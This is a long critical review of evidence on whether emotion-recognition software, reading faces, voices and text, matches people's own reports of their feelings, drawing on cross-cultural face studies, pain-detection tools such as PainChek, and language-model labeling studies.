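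The Hadza often described actions rather than emotions, so their low scores do not mean that the faces were meaningless to them. The smiling person was "smiling" or "laughing" according to 58 percent, and 42 percent said the pouting person was crying. A basic emotion theorist could reasonably count "crying" as recognizing sadness. Gendron and colleagues do not, because people can describe an action without inferring a feeling, and because some Hadza also said the person with the wrinkled nose was crying. Counting such answers would raise the score for sadness considerably but barely change the scores for fear, disgust or surprise.

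The choice of pictures also favored the Americans, because the researchers used only photographs that at least 75 percent of a separate group of American raters had labeled with the intended emotion.

In a second experiment, 54 Hadza heard a short story that named an emotion, then chose between two faces. The researchers varied how the two faces differed to find out what people relied on. The table shows the estimated probability of choosing the expected face. Guessing would give 50 percent.

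| How the two faces differed | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | 80% | 90% |
| Valence only | 77% | 87% |
| Arousal only | 62% | 83% |
| Neither | 64% | 87% |

The Hadza did best when one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. When they could not use valence or arousal to choose, they still did somewhat better than chance, mostly because of their results for fear. Those with no schooling and little Swahili scored clearly above chance only for fear.

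This result favors software that reports valence over software that reports emotion categories. But the smile was the only clearly pleasant expression, and participants judged only posed faces. The experiment supports the idea that people in very different societies see a smile as pleasant, but it doesn't show that people who smile feel good.

Studies of other small-scale societies have had mixed results. Gendron and colleagues count four of 11 studies published since 2008 as consistent with universality. In one of those four, according to Crivelli and colleagues, people in Burkina Faso chose the expected answer 47.5 percent of the time, ranging from 30 percent for fear to 84 percent for happiness. The chance rate was 12.5 percent. Gendron (2018) concluded from the newer research that people make sense of facial movements in diverse ways. Much of the critical evidence comes from researchers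 who already doubted universality. Barrett coauthored both the Himba and Hadza studies, and Russell coauthored the Trobriand one.

### Six million videos

The strongest evidence for shared patterns comes from a study in *Nature*. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021), written by two of the researchers, summarizes it for general readers. The researchers tested whether similar facial expressions appear in similar situations around the world, rather than asking people what faces mean. They used 6 million public videos from 144 countries, grouped into 12 regions.

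One neural network scored the faces for 16 expressions, such as "awe" and "triumph". For the first 3 million videos, another network used the pictures, titles and descriptions to identify the context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. The researchers calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each region. "Awe" was more common in videos of fireworks, "amusement" in videos of practical jokes, and "triumph" in videos of sports. The regions shared about 70 percent of these associations, and neighboring regions were usually more alike than distant ones.

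An expression can be universal without being reliable enough to diagnose anything. The 70 percent measures how similar the patterns are across regions, not how often a given situation produces a given face. For example, if a "triumph" face appeared in 4 percent of sports videos and 2 percent of other videos in every region (these numbers are invented), the regions would match perfectly, but 96 percent of sports videos would contain no such face.

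### What the network learned from its raters

According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India labeled the 186,744 short clips used to train the face network, averaging about 1.5 ratings per clip. Barrett warned that such a network can absorb its raters' beliefs, and pointed out that these raters had to choose from emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl".

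Because of this, the study cannot show that people in Brazil or Japan would see awe in the faces that the network labels "awe". The criticism is weaker against the claim that people make similar faces in similar situations, because for that claim "awe" can simply be a name for a pattern of facial movement. If people in different regions moved their faces in unrelated ways while watching fireworks, the network's "awe" score would not rise during fireworks in every region, whatever the raters believed about awe.

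That defense works only if the score depends on facial movement. The raters saw each face highlighted within its video, so a stadium in the background could have led them to choose "triumph". The network analyzed only the face, but it might have picked up clues such as face paint or the glow of fireworks. The researchers repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, using only the accompanying text to identify the context, and found similar but slightly weaker associations. This rules out faces influencing the context labels, but clues to the context could still have influenced the expression scores.

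The labels also limited which cultural differences the study could find. The raters used 28 categories, and the researchers kept the 16 on which the network performed best. If people in one region have an expression that none of the 16 covers, the comparison would miss it.

The study also can't separate the effects of evolution from those of cultural contact, since people who upload videos have usually watched other people's. That distinction may not matter to a software company, which needs to know what its customers' expressions indicate about their feelings. But Cowen told Scientific American that the researchers were not claiming to infer feelings from expressions. He said the same expression at sporting events in two cultures might accompany a more positive experience in one than in the other.

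### Imitated faces and filmed reactions

Cowen's group later tried to solve the problem of labels from a single culture. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company that has sold emotion recognition software.

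The participants looked at photographs of faces, imitated them in front of a webcam, and used 48 terms to rate what the person in each photograph was feeling. Other people in the same countries rated the imitations. The researchers then trained a network to predict each country's average ratings from the imitations alone. Because they had assigned the photographs at random, the network could not rely on the age, clothes or surroundings of the person in the original photograph. They also gave the network no information about how emotion words translate, so it could have learned that a face called joyful in one country was called sad in another.

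The network identified 28 kinds of expression with a consistent meaning in at least one country, and 21 of them had very similar meanings in all six countries. Overall, 63 percent of the variation in meaning was shared. The rest includes the effects of translation problems and sampling error as well as cultural differences. People in three countries associated one expression with awkwardness, while people in Ethiopia associated it with determination and people in Venezuela with craving.

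These results favor universality much more than those from the Hadza, but the populations were very different. Everyone in the study by Brooks and colleagues had a computer, and in three of the six countries they answered in English. They were also imitating expressions, so the study does not show what people's faces do when they feel something.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) examined how facial expressions relate to feelings. The researchers filmed people watching 2,185 short videos, such as scenes of births, accidents and practical jokes, and asked them what they felt. They collected 45,231 recordings, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan.

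This design also makes the raters' beliefs less of a problem. The researchers again used labels from human raters and a network trained on labels from raters in India, but only to describe the faces. They then fitted a model relating these descriptions to the participants' self-reports. If participants had reported boredom when making the faces that raters called "awe", the model could have learned that.

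Predictions from one person's recording correlated only weakly with the average feelings that a video evoked (.26 in the United States and .14 in Japan). When the researchers averaged many people's expressions and corrected for sampling error, the correlations rose to .70 and .80. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal about the feelings a trailer evokes from the faces of a large audience, but little from one viewer's face. The correlations may be higher than they would be in ordinary life, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. They added this instruction after some people in a pilot said they had held back.

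Expressions of several emotions, including joy and disgust, were much less intense in Japan. A model trained in one country did worse in the other until the researchers adjusted for this difference. Software that uses the same intensity threshold everywhere could therefore miss many pleased customers in Tokyo, even if they smile for the same reasons as customers in Chicago. Only 61 participants took the Japanese survey, so the finding needs checking with more people.

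Average reports of arousal in response to the videos had a correlation of about zero between the English and Japanese surveys, after adjustment for disagreement within each group. The correlation was .74 for valence and above .9 for amusement, fear and sadness. A vendor that sells an arousal score for use with both groups would need to explain which group's concept of arousal the score measures.

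The table shows which part of the question each design addresses.

| Design | Production | Perception | Felt state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching faces to given words or stories (Fore, Trobriand Islanders) | Not measured | Measured, but limited choices can raise agreement | Not measured |
| Sorting or naming faces freely (Himba, Hadza) | Not measured | Measured, but differences in vocabulary can lower agreement | Not measured |
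| Scoring faces in public videos (2021) | Measured with labels from one country | Not compared across cultures | Not measured |
| Imitating and rating photographs (2024) | Imitations only | Measured in six countries | Not measured |
| Filming reactions to videos (2024) | Measured, with instructions to be expressive | Not compared across cultures | Measured by self-report |

Only the last design tests what an emotion detector is supposed to do, and researchers have rarely used it outside wealthy countries. To test a detector it wants to sell in Kenya, a company would need to film people there in the situations where customers will use it and ask them how they feel.

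## Face and voice readings compared with people's own reports

Researchers seldom compare a system's output with what people say they felt, partly because self-reports are harder to collect than observer labels. In *The Emotion-Memory Link*, Tsfasman, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) point out other advantages of observer labels. Several annotators can rate the same moment, and they judge outward behavior, which is also the only information the software has.

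### Speakers and their listeners

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on listeners' labels can predict how speakers rate themselves. They know of only two collections of recordings in which speakers rated their own valence and arousal. In MuSE, people gave 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes and rated their feelings after each one. In IEMOCAP, actors performed dialogues, then watched the recordings and rated 2,411 short segments.

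The researchers trained a voice model on listeners' ratings of podcasts and compared its output with listeners' and speakers' ratings. The scores below are concordance correlation coefficients (CCC), where 1 is an exact match. For MuSE, the first column of scores uses the listeners' average rating over each monologue.

| Recordings | Scale | Listeners and speakers | Model and listeners | Model and speakers |
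|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE (unscripted) | Arousal | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| MuSE (unscripted) | Valence | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| IEMOCAP (acted) | Arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP (acted) | Valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On MuSE, the model's predictions matched listeners' ratings of arousal fairly well but were almost unrelated to how activated the speakers said they felt. A better model of the same kind would not help, because the listeners' ratings didn't match the speakers' either. Speakers gave only one rating for two minutes of speech, which may have made the comparison less precise, but they rated valence the same way and some agreement remained.

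The results on IEMOCAP look much more encouraging. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably because the actors rated themselves afterwards from the recordings. An actor watching a clip sees and hears what any other observer would, and may rate the performance instead of remembering the feeling. MuSE is therefore the better guide to how such a model would do with ordinary speakers. When the researchers trained the voice model further on the actors' self-reports, its valence score on MuSE fell from 0.26 to 0.04. Training on self-reports therefore doesn't solve the problem if they come from a situation unlike the one where the model will be used.

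Valence was easier to predict when people talked about things that mattered to them. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, read each transcript, rate its personal significance to the speaker from 1 to 5, and estimate valence. On MuSE, its valence estimates had a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. Models that read the transcript consistently did better than the voice model in these comparisons, so much of the success came from what people said rather than their tone of voice.

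Part of the improvement may come from the CCC itself, which rises when the ratings vary more, even if the model's errors stay the same size. Suppose a model's estimates equal the speakers' ratings plus random errors. If the ratings vary half as much as the errors, the CCC is 0.33. If they vary twice as much, it is 0.89. Significant monologues may have been more extreme, some very pleasant and others very unpleasant. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence, but that doesn't rule this out, because the two extremes would cancel each other out. A model that works only for strong feelings could still be useful to someone looking for people in distress.

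### A robot's impression of its users

General-purpose models can describe a whole scene, which might bring their readings closer to what a person feels. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions of people's emotions with those of 60 online annotators. The 36 videos showed a robot handing over parts for a wooden bird feeder, and each annotator described three of them. The researchers converted each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average similarity between Gemini's descriptions and the annotators' was 0.860.

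In a second study, 40 people assembled bags of candy with supplies that a robot brought them. In two of three rounds, the robot stopped out of reach by design. After each delivery attempt, participants wrote down what they were feeling, and these reports had an average similarity of 0.693 to Gemini's descriptions of the videos.

Hong and colleagues think the lower figure most likely reflects the difference between observed and felt emotion. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks. The annotators answered the same question as Gemini, about what "the human" was expressing, while the participants wrote about themselves. Differences in wording alone could lower the similarity. The scale is also hard to interpret, because an older system that returned phrases such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" still scored 0.771 in the first study. Researchers could have annotators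 describe the candy-bag videos too, to see how much of the drop remains when the task is the same.

The robot used Gemini's description to adapt one of its apologies, and 31 of the 40 participants preferred this to a fixed apology. But Gemini's descriptions were about as similar to the self-reports for those 31 (0.697) as for the other nine (0.678). Users may like a robot that responds to their emotions whether or not it has identified them correctly.

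### Neutral faces in a car that brakes late

Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator of an automated car. In the harshest version of the drive, the car cornered hard and braked late for a pedestrian. Participants used a knob to rate their comfort continuously from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable) while a webcam filmed their faces. Average comfort fell clearly during cornering and braking.

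The researchers could analyze the faces of 24 people, each of whom experienced the harshest drive twice. The software classified 15 of them as neutral throughout. It classified eight of the other nine as happy at some point, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four as surprised. Fear was never the dominant label for anyone.

This classifier tends to mistake fear for sadness or surprise, but poor software does not obviously explain the result. When the researchers compared the videos with the comfort ratings, they found no visible reactions that the classifier had missed. However, eye-tracking glasses, dim light and a camera above eye level could have hidden small movements from both the researchers and the classifier. The participants also knew they were in a simulator, so they may have disliked the driving without being afraid. People in real danger might look more frightened.

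The study shows more clearly the risk of using faces to measure comfort. A carmaker that treated neutral faces as contentment and smiles as enjoyment could conclude that passengers didn't mind the late braking, when the smiles may well have expressed relief that it was over.

A neural network that received only the car's acceleration predicted the comfort ratings better than one that used skin conductance, with an average error of 1.33 points compared with 1.66. The test was easy because the same acceleration patterns appeared in the training data. Still, for a passenger in a car that brakes late, the situation may well be more informative than the face.

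### Pain, the closest case to displeasure

Pain is a useful test of methods for detecting suffering because it is unpleasant by definition. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection* (Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which begins "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". Researchers can also cause brief pain safely, and most adults can rate it from 0 to 10. But people can suffer without being in pain, so a good pain detector could still miss grief or loneliness.

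Many face systems use the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI), which adds up the strengths of several action units (AUs):

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43.

These stand for a lowered brow, raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes. The score describes movement, and all of these movements also occur without pain. Raised cheeks, for instance, are part of the Duchenne smile. *PainNet* (2025) therefore trains a model to predict the patient's own rating for a whole session, instead of scoring each video frame by its action units.

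*ReMiX-MAE* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.07) between average PSPI and self-reported pain in 72 clinical videos. Some patients scored high because talking moved their brows and eyelids, while others reported severe pain but showed little expression. The main experiments excluded eight recordings in which the score and the patient's report disagreed extremely. A hospital could not exclude such patients, so its results would probably be worse.

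Tarkhan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between their system's pain scores and the ratings given by 50 fully alert patients who had just had surgery. The system compares each patient's face with a baseline recording of it, adds up weighted action units, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if an emotion classifier labels the face angry or by 0.7 if it labels the face happy. Using each patient's own baseline probably helps, but the system records it shortly after surgery, when the patient may already be in pain. The system's scores and the patients' ratings also both fell over the half hour, which may account for some of the correlation.

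The system assigned 78.5 percent of assessments to the correct one of four pain levels, but it recognized only 44 percent of severe pain cases. The study also excluded three patients who needed opioids during the half hour and were probably among those in the most pain. A nurse could not safely rely on such a system to find the patients who need help most urgently.

Observers often miss mild pain in people's faces. In *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating*, observers' judgments of faces correlated with people's own ratings only when those ratings were 30 or more on the visual analog scale. Observers thought most people below that level had no pain. Even clearly painful pressure often produces little expression. In *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses in Older Adults*, 51 older adults showed an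 open mouth 33 percent of the time and a frown 13 percent of the time when researchers applied such pressure.

Researchers can also check software against a known cause of pain instead of a rating. BioVid, a widely used collection, contains videos of volunteers having heat applied to their skin. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* cites a 2022 model that distinguished the strongest heat from no pain with 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

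### Patients who cannot say what hurts

People with advanced dementia often cannot report their pain, and staff often fail to notice it. Staff used PainChek, an app designed for these people, for more than 2.1 million assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents between 2018 and 2023, according to *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*.

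The app scans the face for three seconds to detect nine movements associated with pain. A caregiver then completes a checklist of 33 other signs, such as particular sounds, movements and changes in behavior. Each facial movement or other sign counts as one point, so most of the possible points come from the caregiver's checklist. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild, 12 to 15 moderate, and 16 or more severe. A person with all nine facial movements but no other signs would score 9, which counts as mild pain.

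Since these patients can't confirm the result, researchers compare it with other observation scales. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) covers 103 residents of US nursing homes. Some of the researchers work for PainChek. One rater used PainChek and another independently used the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer scores signs such as vocal sounds and facial expression. The table shows how often the app agreed with the Abbey scale and how often a repeat app assessment gave the same result. The repeat figures come from PainChek's *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, a support page that also summarizes the study.

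| Pain level | Agreement with Abbey scale | Same result on repeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 56% |
| Moderate | 75.0% | 52.9% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 25% |

Agreement for mild pain missed the study's target. Severe pain was rare, so the percentages for it are very uncertain. Mak and colleagues also report a predictive value of 38.3 percent for severe pain, which presumably means that most residents the app rated as being in severe pain were not, according to the Abbey scale. When a state is rare, many detections of it are false alarms, as with scowls and anger.

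Observation scales can give quite different results for the same patients. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients with dementia*, assessed 63 people in two London-area hospitals. PainChek found no pain in 86 percent of assessments at rest, while PAINAD, another observation scale, indicated pain in 40 percent of patients at rest. The correlation between the two was 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after the patients had moved. One researcher completed PainChek, PAINAD and a second comparison scale for each patient, so a general impression of the patient could have raised the correlations.

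Two people who used PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same pain level 78 percent of the time. But nearly all patients were in the "no pain" category, so the two raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement. Another correction, which is more reliable when most cases fall into one category, gave 0.76.

Automated scoring of the face may still remove some bias. Brett and Severn, in a review for Canadian health services, describe a study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total PainChek scores than other residents. The difference disappeared when the researchers used only the automated face score, so caregivers may have overlooked signs of pain in the Indigenous residents or not been trained to interpret them. Brett and Severn also found that the studies then available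 were linked to the company that makes the app, and that each had fewer than 40 participants, mostly white. None tested whether the app led to better pain management.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) allows PainChek only as an aid for trained staff assessing nonverbal nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia. It requires software of this type to prove its accuracy against "a relevant clinical reference standard". For PainChek, that standard was the observer-rated Abbey scale, so the evidence shows how closely the app's results match an observer's. If a resident in pain lies still and quiet, the results could match because both missed the pain.

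### Does a reading inherit the limits of self-report?

All these studies face the same problem of validity:

1. To check a reading of someone's feeling, one needs to know the feeling independently of the reading.
2. That knowledge nearly always comes from asking the person.
3. The reading therefore inherits the limits of self-report.

The history of the thermometer suggests that checking an instrument may not always require independent knowledge of what it measures. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with it. Thermometers eventually proved so consistent with one another, and so useful for predicting events such as boiling, that people used them to correct touch, as when the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

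Emotion software might earn trust in the same way if systems that worked on very different principles agreed and made successful predictions. Many current systems agree partly because they were trained on similar labels. Emotion software also differs from a thermometer because it is meant to measure how a person feels. A thermometer reading can show that someone is wrong about the water's temperature, but it can't show that the water doesn't feel warm to them.

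A known cause can sometimes establish that someone is in pain without a self-report. Kreshnik Hoti, a PainChek researcher, and colleagues tested a version of the app for infants by observing babies just before, during and after immunization. It's safe to assume that the needle hurts, but not that it hurts every baby equally. Heat experiments have a similar limit, since the same temperature can hurt one person and merely warm another. For BioVid, researchers therefore set the temperatures individually, after asking each volunteer when the heat became painful and when it became intolerable, so their check against a known cause still depended on self-report.

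Bodily measures are no substitute either. Van Elburg and colleagues point out that skin conductance responds similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. Memory offers a more indirect check, because people tend to remember emotional events better. If observer labels capture real feelings, they should help identify the moments people remember. Tsfasman and colleagues tested this on 30 online group conversations and found that the relationship between labels and memory was no stronger than chance could explain. However, the annotators had rated each group as a whole, which could hide what individuals felt, and the test relied on people's own reports of what they remembered.

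So the second premise is weakest for strong feelings with an obvious cause. It is strongest for the degree of a feeling.

**Can software be more accurate than the reports used to check it?** In principle, yes. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated,

r(software, report) = r(software, feeling) × r(report, feeling),

where r is a correlation. If reports correlate at 0.8 with feelings and software correlates at 0.6 with reports, the software must correlate at 0.75 with feelings. A perfect detector would score only 0.8 against these reports. Critics of emotion software should therefore not treat every mismatch as the software's mistake. But the formula cannot rescue a correlation near zero, such as the one between PSPI and reported pain in *ReMiX-MAE*, unless the reports are nearly worthless too.

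### What is wrong with asking

People's own reports have serious faults. People forget what they felt, and they may reinterpret it in light of what happened next. Hong and colleagues suspect that this affected their participants, who described their emotions only after the robot had finished its delivery attempt. Asking sooner, or repeatedly during the day, reduces this problem but interrupts what people are doing.

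People also have reasons to misreport. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning methods* (2025) cites studies suggesting that some patients exaggerate pain to get stronger treatment. An employee whose manager asks about their mood has a reason to sound cheerful. Software might avoid this problem at first, but people who know a camera is scoring them can change their expressions too.

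Some people, including those with alexithymia, cannot easily name what they feel. A person who can't choose between "anxious" and "angry" may still be able to say they feel bad, so a question about valence may work better than a list of emotions. Researchers usually measure alexithymia with a questionnaire that asks people to report how hard it is for them to know what they feel.

Psychologists typically discover faults in self-report this way. They learn about errors of memory, for example, by comparing what people say later with what they said at the time. Such findings are a good reason to ask people sooner and more carefully, but they do not by themselves give any reason to believe a face-reading system when its reading differs from the person's own report.

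The case for relying on something other than self-report is strongest in dementia. *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, a study using PainChek, argues that self-report is not the gold standard in advanced dementia because it is often neither valid nor reliable. *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses in Older Adults* offers some support, since general cognitive decline appeared to affect participants' facial expressions less than their pain ratings. Few of them frowned, however, so facial expression was a steadier measure than self-report but still not a sensitive one.

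### Can several imperfect measures correct one another?

If no measure is good enough alone, researchers can combine them. Suppose a patient's own reports correlate at 0.4 with face software and at 0.5 with a nurse's ratings, and the software correlates at 0.6 with the nurse (these numbers are invented). If all three make unrelated errors, the formula above applies to each pair, and we can work out how closely each measure follows the feeling. For the software,

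r(software, feeling)² = (0.4 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.48,

so the correlation is about 0.69. The same method gives 0.87 for the nurse and only 0.58 for the patient, which would justify trusting the nurse and the software over the patient.

But the nurse and the software both rely on the patient's face, so the same expression can mislead them both. If it does, the three correlations are compatible with a very different conclusion.

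| Measure | Correlation with feeling if all errors are unrelated | Possible correlation if nurse and software share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's report | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Face software | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Nurse's rating | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Researchers cannot determine from the three correlations which column is right. They need a measure that doesn't depend on how the patient looks. Adding a second face program or another observer would not help much, because they would probably make the same errors.

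Pain researchers control the stimulus, so they can sometimes compare both facial expressions and self-reports with its strength. *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses Can Indicate and Quantify Acute Pain among Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* compared people with these disabilities with a control group. In both groups, facial expression and self-reported pain increased with the strength of the stimulus and correlated with each other. None of the automatic bodily responses, such as heart rate, correlated with the strength of the stimulus. These results make it more reasonable to judge pain from the face when someone with a similar disability cannot answer. They also suggest caution about applying one threshold to everyone, since the disability group showed stronger facial expressions at every level of stimulation. People in that group may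 have felt more pain, or they may only have shown it more.

If a patient with dementia grimaces whenever staff turn them, a nurse can test whether the grimace reflects pain by giving pain relief, turning the patient again later, and seeing whether the grimace has gone. One trial proves little, because the patient may be drowsy or have recovered anyway, but repeated trials could be quite convincing. A similar test is much harder to devise for a call-center worker labeled "frustrated" on screen, but the worker can say how they feel.

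## Text readings compared with writers' own reports

People can state their feelings in writing, but they often leave them out, and they also write "thank you" out of politeness and "lol" out of habit. Software therefore may not read emotions better from text than from faces or voices. Researchers have compared text readings with writers' own reports for single messages, for one person's changing mood, and for whole populations. A method can track a population's mood quite well even if it is nearly useless for individuals.

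### Writers and readers of the same posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users in the United States submit 729 of their own posts, more than half of which included pictures. The writers labeled each post with every emotion they thought it expressed, choosing from the 27 in GoEmotions, or marked it neutral. Six other people then labeled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labeled the posts.

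The researchers combined each group's labels by majority vote and compared the results with the writers' choices. The table gives averages across the emotions. The last column shows macro-F1 after the researchers merged the emotions into joy, love, anger, surprise, fear, sadness and neutral.

| Who labeled the posts | Share of their labels that the writer had chosen | Share of the writers' labels they found | Macro-F1, full list | Macro-F1, seven groups |
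|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 38% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| People similar to the writer | 38% | 29% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People unlike the writer | 36% | 24% | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models found more of the writers' emotions than people did, and their labels were right about as often. The voting rule may have favored the models, though, because an emotion counted only if at least two of the three people in a group chose it, and people agreed with one another less than the models did. The models also labeled only 0.1 percent of the posts neutral, while the writers called 6.3 percent neutral.

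Merging the categories raised every score, so some of the errors were mix-ups between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement. But even with only seven groups to choose from, people and models often chose an emotion quite different from the writer's.

Individual annotators did slightly better when they were similar to the writer, with an average F1 of 0.30 compared with 0.28 when they were not. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race made a statistically significant difference, but the median score stayed at 0.40.

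Readers did best when a post named the feeling or contained a phrase such as "thank you". They did badly with posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its writer had labeled as love, excitement and optimism. Newer models would probably do better on posts with subtle clues, but no model can identify a feeling from a post that contains no clue to it.

The writers' labels have faults too. Li and colleagues found no reasonable justification in the posts for 9.2 percent of the labels, but kept them because they could not check what the writers had felt. These labels are too few to explain most of the mismatch. A more serious limitation is that the writers reported what each post *expressed*, sometimes months after writing it. Someone who posts a cheerful birthday message on a miserable day could truthfully label it "joy". The study therefore tests whether readers understand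 what writers meant to convey, and readers might do even worse at identifying what the writers felt.

### Gratitude in customer service chats

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, came closer to testing felt emotion. They asked 179 people, mostly students, to play customers in written chats with what appeared to be a chatbot. A hidden human operator wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation toward a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant end. Participants then labeled the emotions in their own messages from their first conversation, and three outside annotators labeled the same messages.

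The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.61 among the outside annotators. It averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the participant, meaning they disagreed about 79 percent as much as they would have by chance. A company that checked its labels only by comparing annotators with each other would not have detected this disagreement.

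The problem is clearest with gratitude. The annotators agreed almost perfectly about which messages expressed it (a kappa of 0.96). But of the messages that either the participant or an annotator labeled as grateful, both used the label for 28 percent, and the annotator alone used it for 56 percent. The annotators probably relied on words like "thanks", which customers write whether or not they feel grateful. With relief, fear and admiration, the participant alone reported the emotion in more than 70 percent of the cases where anyone did.

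The participants were acting out scenarios, so some may have thanked the operator without feeling grateful. Real customers might feel more of what they write, but they would still have reasons to be polite to an operator who controls their refund.

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, used a different dataset and also found that readers' labels often fail to match writers' actual states. They report that readers' perceptions are systematically biased, in which case hiring more readers would not solve the problem.

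Developers could instead ask writers to label their own text. For *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) worked with a commercial chatbot that has more than 20,000 users. Their system asked users short questions about their messages as they wrote them. For sentiment analysis, they found these labels better, faster to collect and cheaper than labels from three traditional methods. This weakens the practical case for observer labels, at least for companies that already talk with their users.

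A simpler approach is to tell a language model to answer from the writer's point of view. Meinert, Basile and Koufakou (2026), in *The Role of Emotions*, varied the point of view in the prompt and tested models on datasets labeled by either speakers or observers. They found only mixed evidence that matching the prompt's point of view to the labelers' helps.

### Do emotion words follow a person's mood?

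A nurse or chatbot that looks after someone for several weeks mostly needs to know whether that person is feeling better or worse. Many psychologists have tried to measure such changes with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts the words in a text that appear on its lists of positive and negative emotion words.

*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) compared the emotion words in young adults' Facebook posts with the writers' own reports of how they felt throughout the day. Across four studies, neither measure predicted the other. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were, however, consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about mood that word counts missed.

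The researchers also ran simulations with far more data. The links between words and feelings became statistically significant, but in three of the six models they ran in the wrong direction. With enough data, a word count can therefore look meaningful even when more positive words go with a worse mood.

Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, ran a similar test on everyday speech. The 185 students in the study wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and they reported their emotions four times a day. The researchers transcribed the speech and compared each student's words with that student's reports, using 1,579 matched observations.

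| Measure | Link with self-reported positive emotion | Link with self-reported negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| LIWC negative words | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Number of words spoken | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| Ratings by people who heard the recordings | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The figures are standardized coefficients, on which 0 means no link. The amount students talked was a better guide to their mood than a count of their emotion words. People who heard the recordings did better still with positive emotion but were much less successful with negative emotion, which matters most for detecting distress. They could also hear laughter and tone of voice, so their results do not show how much the words alone reveal. The Facebook study is better evidence of that.

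Word lists fail partly because words have several uses. "Great" is on the positive list, but people also say "a great amount" and "a great disaster". Sun and colleagues cite an earlier check in which human judges found that about 30 percent of the emotion words LIWC counted did not carry the intended emotion. Much everyday talk is also about practical matters, such as ordering food or arranging to meet, which people can discuss in any mood.

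### Language models and mood diaries

Modern language models use context, so they should avoid many of these errors. The competition SemEval-2026 Task 2 tested them on writing by US service-industry workers, who had rated their own valence and arousal each time they wrote. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which gave GPT-5 examples of texts with their writers' ratings and asked it to label new ones.

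GPT-5's readings correlated at 0.67 with the writers' own ratings of valence and at 0.55 with their ratings of arousal. A simpler system built on an older language model scored 0.56 and 0.30. The improvement in arousal came mostly from writers whose earlier texts and ratings were available as examples, perhaps because people use the arousal scale differently.

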